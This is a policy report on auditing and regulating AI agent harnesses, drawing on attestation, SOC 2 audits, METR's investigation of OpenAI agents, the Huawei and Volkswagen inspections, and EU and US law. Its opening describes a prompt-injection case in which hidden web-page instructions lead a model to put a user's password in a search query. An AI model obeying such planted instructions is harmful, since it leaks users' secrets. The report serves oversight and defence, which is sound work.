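A server that handles a single model call only has to return an answer, so the operator can block all other outgoing data, and outsiders can verify the block in the code. An agent also has to send model-written text to search engines, code repositories and other companies' services. Suppose hidden instructions in a web page cause the model to put a user's password in a search query. The password leaks even though the server is running exactly the published code and its attestation is valid. An auditor can learn from the code which tools the model may use and what filters apply, but cannot predict everything the model will send.

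Attestation can prove that a harness sent a query to an outside tool's address, but only the tool's operator could attest what happened to the query there. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers protected processors, cryptographic proofs and repeated execution by several parties, and concludes that none is sufficient for today's agents that rely on outside model services. It finds cryptographic proofs better suited to small tools than to large models.

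Apple has partly addressed this by bringing tools inside the protected system. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists new chapters in Apple's security guide on agents that coordinate tools across several attested servers. The servers check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device. For some data held elsewhere, Apple uses a technique that hides which record the server is fetching. These methods work for tools that Apple runs or can adapt, but a coding agent must also use the websites and plug-ins that the user's project requires.

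Agents also need to keep data between calls, but privacy promises are easiest to check on servers that retain nothing. Even sol pbc's single-model service caches recent prompts until newer ones replace them or the machine restarts. Google plans to give Private AI Compute persistent memory, encrypted with keys held only on the user's devices. The server would still have to decrypt that memory each time the model uses it, so auditors would need to check the code that saves the memory as well as the code that generates responses.

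If a server-side harness changed as often as the Claude Code client, outsiders would have to examine about one new image a day. Apple's guide has a chapter on configuration that can change while a server is running. A vendor that used such settings to avoid new images would have to log the settings too.

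## Audits by hired or invited third parties

Attestation can show outsiders which software a server runs, but somebody still has to read that software. A vendor that won't publish it can show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor with internal access can also check promises that users can't, such as a promise to delete conversations after 30 days. The public usually sees only the auditor's conclusion, so readers need to know what the auditor examined and on what terms.

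### What the usual certificates cover

Companies that sell software to businesses often point customers to a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm issues under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and lists the controls (procedures and safeguards) it uses to meet the institute's criteria. Every report must cover the security criteria; the criteria for privacy, confidentiality, availability and processing integrity are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

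An ISO 42001 certificate covers how an organization manages AI. The standard requires policies, risk assessments and clear responsibilities, among other things. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system. In a source review, they read its code, usually to look for security flaws.

Anthropic's promise that Claude Code's metrics contain no code or file paths shows how much these products differ.

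| Product | What the outsider examines | Does it compare telemetry with the documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls that the company chose | Only if one of the controls requires it |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing AI | Almost certainly not |
| Penetration test | Ways for an attacker to get in | Only by accident |
| Source review | Code, for the problems named in the contract | Yes, if the contract asks for it |

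For a SOC 2 report, the accounting firm might take a sample of new metrics and check that someone at the company approved each one, without looking at what the client sends. A penetration tester would probably capture the client's traffic and might notice an undocumented metric, but would have little reason to report it unless an attacker could exploit it. A source reviewer could find every line of code that sends a metric and compare each one with the documentation.

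*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains why attestations, the type of audit that includes SOC 2, tend to miss such problems. In an attestation, management asserts that its program is adequate, and the auditor looks for evidence that supports the assertion. One security expert quoted in the paper compares this to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. Another says that an assessor checks whether the company has a policy against weak passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak password.

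### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order required an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that the accounting firm PwC had tested a program Facebook itself had defined, with nine assertions and 61 supporting controls. By contrast, an FTC official had predicted that auditors would make sure companies kept the promises in their privacy policies.

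PwC concluded in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" of privacy, according to EPIC, an advocacy group whose complaints helped bring about the order. During those years, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used an app to collect data on as many as 87 million users, and the data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015, midway through the period the 2017 assessment covers. According to CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*, the text was too heavily redacted to show whether the executives had informed PwC.

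PwC may have been right about the controls it tested. One of them only required app developers to agree to Facebook's data policies, so it could have worked perfectly even though Kogan broke Facebook's terms.

In its 2013 assessment, PwC did warn that it had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that for the next two assessments, Facebook replaced this control with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data policy, and PwC listed no exceptions to the new control. The FTC order allowed this because the company under assessment chose the standard.

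Facebook also influenced what PwC left out. In 2015 the FTC asked how the assessment had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. PwC had excluded affiliates that still operated independently, saying that the order covered only Facebook. PwC addressed this explanation to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC.

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. The consulting firm Protiviti wrote the first assessment under these terms in 2021. MLex reported that it ran to 230 pages and concluded that "substantial additional work is required". The new order also placed more requirements on Facebook,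 so stricter auditing does not fully explain the difference. But PwC had noticed the problem with phone makers eight years earlier, and the old terms let Facebook remove the finding by changing the control.

### The allegations against Delve

PwC did perform the tests it described, but in 2026 an anonymous source accused the startup Delve of helping companies get SOC 2 reports with hardly any testing. Delve promised customers that its software would get them a report in days instead of months, and it had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

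DeepDelver published leaked reports in *Delve* and wrote that Delve's web pages listed security measures its customers had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes two further allegations, that Delve fabricated evidence and that it sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny.

Development Corporate reports that 99.8 percent of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical boilerplate. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the same share as a count, 493. Both figures probably come from the same leak, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Some identical text is normal because audit firms use templates. The repeated grammatical errors and nonsensical sentences are more suspicious, since they suggest that nobody read the reports closely. The most serious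 allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance, because then no test result could have changed them.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Delve also denied generating audit reports. That may be literally true, because an outside firm has to sign a SOC 2 report, but it doesn't address the allegation that the firms signed whatever Delve had prepared. The startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and WeMoral reports a class action. None of these accounts mentions a finding by a court or regulator, so the allegations remain unproven.

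DeepDelver named Lovable, which makes an AI app builder, among Delve's clients. Lovable replied that it is not a Delve customer, which leaves open whether it used to be one. Companies that choose an AI coding tool partly for its SOC 2 badge should therefore ask for the full report and check which firm signed it and whether the tests it describes fit the product. IANS warns that companies may be liable if they relied on a certificate that turns out to be flawed.

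### Degrees of access

Even an honest and capable auditor can only test what the company makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several degrees of access. With black-box access, an auditor can query a model and see its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal workings and modify it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as source code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. The paper argues that auditors with only black-box access can miss failures and often cannot explain the ones they find.

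*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box testing, because such testing produces evidence about the specific system being audited. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but the vendor of an agent harness can use remote configuration to give the auditor's account different settings from everyone else's. An invited auditor should therefore run some tests from accounts that the vendor doesn't know about.

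Every user of a harness already has black-box access, so an auditor who gets nothing more can do little beyond repeating outsiders' captures and statistical tests. An auditor with more access can read the server's source code to see what the server can do with a prompt, and its logs to see what it did. The auditor can also interview staff about why a feature exists. In the Grok Build affair, such interviews might have established why the client uploaded whole repositories.

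*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, based on how much access auditors have. Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Glaring gaps | $300,000–600,000 |
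| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Negligence, and practice that differs from policy | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

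Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now, AAL-4 infeasible for now, and the costs very uncertain. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit is therefore well suited to a careless vendor but could miss behavior that a vendor is deliberately hiding.

The proposal would need some changes to cover harnesses. It excludes companies that only build products on other companies' models. It also focuses on four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior of AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. A vendor secretly collecting its users' data does not clearly fall under any of them.

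### METR's terms at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the behavior of some OpenAI agents after a security incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out in unusual detail what the investigators could see and what they could publish.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned to stay for two. On the first visit, they worked with a selection of about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity. After they raised questions in their first draft about how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After they noted in their second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a much larger set,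 which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigation as first planned would have covered less than a quarter of these transcripts.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved and searching the training data.

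OpenAI chose the dates that METR investigated. The two agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, and excluded the company's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. For example, METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

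METR put a redaction statement on the first page of its report, stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text. Readers still have to take METR's word for that, but METR would have had to withhold or change the statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the transcripts. It acknowledged that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but even unpaid auditors have an incentive to soften their criticism if they depend on companies to invite them.

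### Payment and publication

An auditor who charges a fee has a stronger reason to please the company, which can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues want companies to pay auditors the same whatever they find, but they recognize that auditors would still hope for repeat business. In other industries, rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. Because there are so few leading AI companies, auditors who specialize in them may find it hard to stay under this limit.

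Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor with the easiest terms. They call for research into ways of paying auditors that don't involve the audited company. A group of large customers could commission a harness audit together. The auditor would then work for the people who rely on the result, although the vendor would still have to agree to give the auditor access.

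The audited company also tends to control who reads the findings. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see a SOC 2 report, and the public versions of the Facebook assessments were so heavily redacted that they revealed little. Vendors have good reasons to keep details such as unpatched flaws and other customers' data secret, but much less reason to withhold the scope of the audit, the list of what the auditor couldn't examine, or any finding that a promise was false.

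### How quickly a report goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to system prompts, filters, routing and tools can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a vendor releases a new version every week, and each release has a 5 percent chance of making a particular finding wrong. The chance that the finding still holds after *k* releases is:

0.95ᵏ

The probability that all of an audit's findings are still correct falls below one half at the 14th release. At about one release a week, that is a little over three months after the audit. At Claude Code's pace of about one release a day, it is two weeks. METR took four weeks from its agreement with OpenAI to publication, which is fast for an audit, but a report on Claude Code that took as long would probably be wrong about something by the time it came out.

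Findings in an annual SOC 2 report are even more likely to be out of date. If the vendor releases a new version every week and the accounting firm delivers the report eight weeks after the period it covers, the report is already eight versions behind. Customers then rely on it for another year, by which time the vendor has made 60 releases. If each release has a 5 percent chance of making a finding wrong, the finding has about a 5 percent chance of still being true at the end of that year. The per-release figure is invented, and findings about slow-changing matters such as staff training would last much longer. But the calculation leaves out remote configuration, which can make a finding wrong without any release.

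Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behavior automatically. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. For a harness, the auditor could automatically capture traffic on every release and call for a new review if the client contacts an unfamiliar server.

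### A scope for auditing a harness

An audit of a harness's documentation would start with the vendor's promises rather than its controls. Gray's criticisms of the FTC assessments include their failure to identify a company's privacy promises and to map where consumers' data goes. The auditor would collect every dated statement about data, prompts and models, test each one, and report whether it was true, false or impossible to check.

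The report would list the version and hash of each client file it covers on each platform, so that users could check whether they are running a build the auditor examined. If possible, the auditor would also rebuild the client privately from the vendor's source.

For remote settings, the vendor would give the auditor a list of all flags, their possible values, the rules for which users get which value, and the history of changes. The auditor would compare this list with the flags in the client program, since a flag that appears only in the program means the list is incomplete. In Grok Build's case, the history would show when the company turned off repository uploads and for which accounts.

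The auditor should check the whole history and not just a sample. Suppose a vendor made 300 changes in a year, three of which contradicted its documentation. The chance that a random sample of 25 changes misses all three is:

(275 × 274 × 273) / (300 × 299 × 298) ≈ 0.77

A script could compare all 300 changes with the documentation's main promises, leaving the auditor to read the doubtful ones.

To check server-side prompts, the auditor would read the templates, the code that fills them in and the rules for choosing a model. They would also send ordinary requests from accounts unknown to the vendor, then pick some of them and watch an engineer retrieve the exact prompt each one produced and the name of the model that answered. Because the auditor picks the requests only after the server has handled them, the vendor can't prepare special answers. It could still falsify its logs, so this test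 offers limited protection against a vendor determined to deceive. If the vendor keeps no logs, the auditor would have to watch the requests as the server processes them.

To check data flows, the auditor would follow a canary beyond the point where a network capture ends, searching the vendor's databases, backups and outside services such as Datadog and Sentry, including any compressed files. They would repeat the search after the promised deletion date, which is 30 days out for some Claude Code accounts. They could test xAI's promise to delete the uploaded repositories in the same way, because one of them contained cereblab's marker. Anthropic keeps some data for five years, which is too long to wait, so the auditor would have to examine the deletion program and its records instead.

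The contract would let the vendor correct factual errors and request redactions, but not approve the conclusions. It would set a publication date and require a redaction statement like METR's. If the vendor refused access to anything, the auditor would list what was withheld in the report and mark every promise that depends on it as unverified.

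## Inspection by regulators

A regulator with inspection power can demand documents, source code, access or tests that a vendor could withhold from an invited auditor, and can usually fine a company that refuses. No regulator appears to have announced an inspection of an agent harness, but governments have examined other companies' closed-source software. Two of those cases show what can go wrong even when inspectors have legal authority or government backing.

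### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. The British government wanted to know what was in the Chinese company's equipment, which British phone and broadband networks were using. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. A parliamentary committee wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to employ them instead. A government review kept them at Huawei, mainly to preserve their full access to equipment, code and design teams, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security*. From 2014, a board oversaw the centre, with the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

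*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* covers a year in which 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The software of one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts network traffic. A later version of the software had only six copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

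The inspectors also found code that would have misled a hasty reader. Huawei's rules told programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. Some source files called the safe functions, but a definition elsewhere replaced them with unsafe ones when the program was compiled. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. Even so, the NCSC did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

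The centre had much more trouble showing that the code it read was the code running in Britain's networks. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only the source code for features that British operators had bought. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020), Huawei promised the full code and build environments in December 2016. The full code seems to have started arriving in 2017.

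Having all the source did not solve the problem, because Huawei's build process was disorganized. The virtual machines that compiled the software held leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and the inspectors could not easily recreate many of the build environments. In 2018 they had one repeatable build, for a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install it because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2019 that nobody could be confident that Huawei had built the deployed programs from the inspected source.

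By the end of 2019, the centre had verified eight product builds. It required equivalence, not a bit-for-bit match, so it accepted differences that were easy to explain. But Huawei still treated the matching as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that the work would last. Four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyze a different body of code for each operator.

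A regulator that requested only source code for its inspection of an agent vendor would face the same problems. It would also need the build environment and instructions for a private rebuild, and the history of the vendor's remote settings.

The centre was mostly independent. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked its independence every year and found no major concerns in 2018. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) discloses that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board was right to object, because a vendor that can influence the choice of products can keep its worst ones from being examined without falsifying anything.

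### Volkswagen and the official test

Volkswagen presented American regulators with a harder problem than the carelessness Huawei's inspectors mostly dealt with, because its diesel cars could detect the official emissions test. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the cars' software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A week after the EPA made the case public, Yacobucci (2015) reported in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that Volkswagen had admitted to installing this software in nearly half a million cars.

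The researchers exposed the problem without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research center at West Virginia University. The council paid the center about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

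Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe driving three diesel cars over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. They also had two of the cars tested on rollers in a California state laboratory, using the official driving cycle.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, relative to the US limit | In the laboratory |
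|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times | A little over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

The engines were already warm when the road tests began. Cold engines emit more, and the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, so the cars should have had an advantage on the road. Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars or accuse anyone, and confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

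The difference between the road and laboratory readings for the same car was suspicious, even though the low laboratory reading looked fine and the high road reading could have had an innocent cause. A regulator could make the same comparison for a harness by running the same tasks through the access the vendor provides for the inspection and through ordinary accounts that the vendor can't connect to the regulator. If whole repositories leave the machine only with the ordinary accounts, the vendor would need to explain the difference.

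A harness vendor could cheat more easily than Volkswagen did on emissions tests. Volkswagen had to build its test detection into the cars before it sold them, while an agent vendor could recognize an inspector's account, network address or canary files, change one server setting, and change it back the same afternoon. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA added checks for such software to its own tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Harness inspectors should check for test detection from the start.

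It still took more than two years to get an explanation. The researchers tested the cars between March and May 2013 and delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen started a voluntary recall that December, and its engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator on September 3, 2015. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen confessed only when it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The university had found the discrepancy with a small grant, but getting the explanation took a regulator that could block sales. In the Grok Build affair, cereblab found the discrepancy, and nobody with comparable power is known to have tried to get an explanation.

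### What EU inspectors can demand

EU law gives regulators several inspection powers, and which ones apply depends on how the law classifies an agent client. The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface. Under that definition, an agent client is part of an AI system. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is a "product with digital elements", a category that includes software sold or supplied on its own. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries such as social networks, so it normally doesn't apply to a coding agent.

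| Provision | What the regulator can get | Trigger | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 74(12) | Documentation and training, validation and testing data | Relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks | High-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027, for most; August 2, 2028, for those in regulated products |
| AI Act, article 74(13) | Source code | Reasoned request, after other checks fail | High-risk AI systems | Same dates |
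| AI Act, articles 75 and 75a | Information and inspections | Supervision of the AI Act's duties | Systems built on the provider's own model, and those in very large platforms | July 27, 2026 |
| AI Act, article 91 | Documents and other information | Needed to assess compliance | General-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, article 92 | Access to the model, including source code | Article 91 information is insufficient, or systemic risk | General-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
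| Cyber Resilience Act, article 53 | Internal data on design, development and handling of vulnerabilities | Reasoned request, if needed to assess conformity | Products with digital elements | December 11, 2027 |
| DSA, articles 69 and 72 | Inspections, and access to databases and algorithms | Investigation or monitoring | Very large platforms and search engines | August 2023 for the first ones |

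The main duties for high-risk systems begin on the dates in the first two rows. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities can see source code only if they need it to check compliance with those duties, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Authorities therefore have little use for this power before the duties apply. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list anyway, but an agent sold to rank job applicants probably would be.

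#### The AI Office's powers over systems

The Omnibus also changed who supervises most of the major agents. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is now the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against a provider whose system uses its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions for fields such as policing. This seems to cover Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build. National authorities would remain responsible for Cursor when it runs another company's model. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They also apply to American vendors, because the AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

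artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. It can demand information, with fines for misleading answers, and inspect remotely or on site, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that it can accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalty payments.

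Under article 14(4)(j) of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, market surveillance authorities may also obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. This could help expose products that behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. An inspector could subscribe to a coding agent as an ordinary customer, capture its traffic and reverse-engineer the client without the legal uncertainty that private researchers face.

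The AI Office has these powers to enforce the AI Act, but the act requires little of the provider of an ordinary coding agent. The provider must, among other things, tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark certain generated content. No article requires accurate telemetry documentation, so an inspector could enter the vendor's offices and still have no clear legal basis for asking why the client uploads repositories.

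#### Access to models

The European Commission has more intrusive powers over general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties of providers of the most advanced ones. It can first request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, as SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) sets out. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and appoint outside experts to help, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model and its source code as the most significant part of this power.

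The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the model's weights (its learned parameters), its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is answering. Inspectors may get as much access as any of the provider's employees. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, a stricter test of independence than most voluntary audits apply.

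These inspection powers apply to the model, so they don't cover the client. Whether they cover the server side is less clear. A vendor's hosting infrastructure may contain the code that adds hidden instructions or sends a request to another model, so inspectors would have good reason to examine it when studying how the deployed model behaves. A vendor could argue that this code is part of the system, not the model. Nobody has tested this question in public.

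The regulation also lets the Commission make the provider turn off any logging that could track the Commission's access. This keeps the provider from learning what the inspectors are testing. However, the provider has to know which sessions to leave out of its logs, so it could make the harness behave well only in those sessions. The Commission should therefore repeat at least some of its tests from ordinary accounts.

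#### Other EU laws

The Cyber Resilience Act is a better fit for undocumented uploads. It requires products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose, and a client that uploads a whole repository when asked only to reply "OK" would probably not meet that standard. The act also covers a product's "remote data processing", meaning server software that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Cursor's final prompt building seems to qualify. Most of the act does not apply until December 2027, though some provisions took effect earlier, such as a duty since September 2026 to report exploited vulnerabilities.

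The DSA matters mainly for chatbots inside large platforms. It gives the Commission its strongest powers over services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. In January 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and later that month it opened an investigation into how X had deployed the chatbot. This is about as close as these powers have come to being used on a harness, and the investigation covers Grok on X, not Grok Build.

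Data protection authorities may have the most useful power today. Under article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, they can audit a company and access its premises, its equipment and the personal data it holds. The regulation also requires companies to tell people what data they collect and why. Source code repositories often contain names and email addresses, and one user reported that Grok Build had uploaded personal photos. An authority could therefore investigate such an upload without waiting for the newer laws, though only as far as personal data is involved.

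### US federal and state powers

The United States has no general law on inspecting AI systems, but its law against misleading customers is closely relevant to whether a harness matches its documentation.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, but it does not have to prove intent. It can compel a company to provide documents, data, written answers and testimony. Section 6(b) of the Act also lets it demand reports from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it used this power to question seven companies about AI companion chatbots.

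A 2009 case about tracking software closely resembles the problem of undocumented behavior in harnesses. The FTC accused the retailer Sears of deceiving customers who had installed its software in return for $10. Sears had told them that the software would track their "online browsing", but it also collected bank statements, prescription records and other data from secure websites. Sears had disclosed this only deep inside a long license agreement, which the FTC did not consider enough. Sears settled and agreed to destroy the data.

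By that reasoning, xAI would have a weak defense if it pointed to a setting described in Grok Build's configuration guide, particularly if it also advertised that no code would leave the user's machine. The FTC would have a harder case against Claude Code's hidden date marker. Anthropic did not disclose the marker, but the FTC would have to argue that three bits of information about a user's setup would have mattered to a reasonable customer.

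The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, as it did against Facebook, and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Its investigations are normally confidential, so it may have asked an agent vendor for documents even though there is no public case against one.

State AI laws focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill, and the law gives no agency a right to inspect a developer's code. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but also creates an office in the state's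 Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A secret upload of customers' code would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under either law.

The federal government can also get information as a customer. An executive order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into their contracts and advised against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency might learn from a disclosed prompt that its chatbot has an instruction to favor one side of a political dispute. But the prompt in a government product may differ from the one in the public version, and the contract terms do not cover telemetry.

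### Proposals before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further, but none had become law. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Access or oversight |
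|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Law | Compulsory documents, data and testimony |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, but not in effect until January 1, 2027 | Frameworks, incident reports and an oversight office |
| Federal procurement terms | In effect | Disclosure to the purchasing agency |
| FRONTIER Act | **Not law** (proposal) | Government evaluations |
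| MONITOR Act | **Not law** (proposal) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | **Not law** (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act is the proposal closest to the Huawei centre, but it would use government evaluators instead of company staff. They would depend less on the vendor but might find it harder to get honest answers from its engineers, which is why Britain left its inspectors on Huawei's payroll. If Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

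All three proposals are mainly about dangerous capabilities. An evaluator testing whether a model can help build a weapon has no particular reason to check what the coding client sends to Datadog. Congress could add that task in a sentence or two. It would take little work compared with the rest of the evaluation, because the evaluator would already be on site.

### Objections to compulsory inspection

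Vendors worry first about trade secrets. They do not want competitors to learn their prompts and routing code through a regulator, especially the parts that never leave their servers.

EU law requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential and lets national authorities demand source code only as a last resort. Under the European Commission's rules for proceedings against model providers, a company may get unredacted copies of the evidence against it only through named outside lawyers and experts. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution could require the government to pay compensation if it disclosed trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The ruling does not limit what a regulator may read.

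Britain's inspections of Huawei showed that inspectors can keep code confidential and still tell the public a lot. The 2018 and 2020 reports had no confidential annex and described specific defects in detail. But publication depended on the government's goodwill. According to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the government had released no report since 2021, reportedly because the culture secretary at the time decided to shelve publication. A law that creates inspections should also set a date for publishing the results.

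#### Trade agreements

Several trade agreements restrict government demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids a government from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition for importing, selling or using the software in its country. The CPTPP, a pact among 12 countries, has a similar clause for mass-market software.

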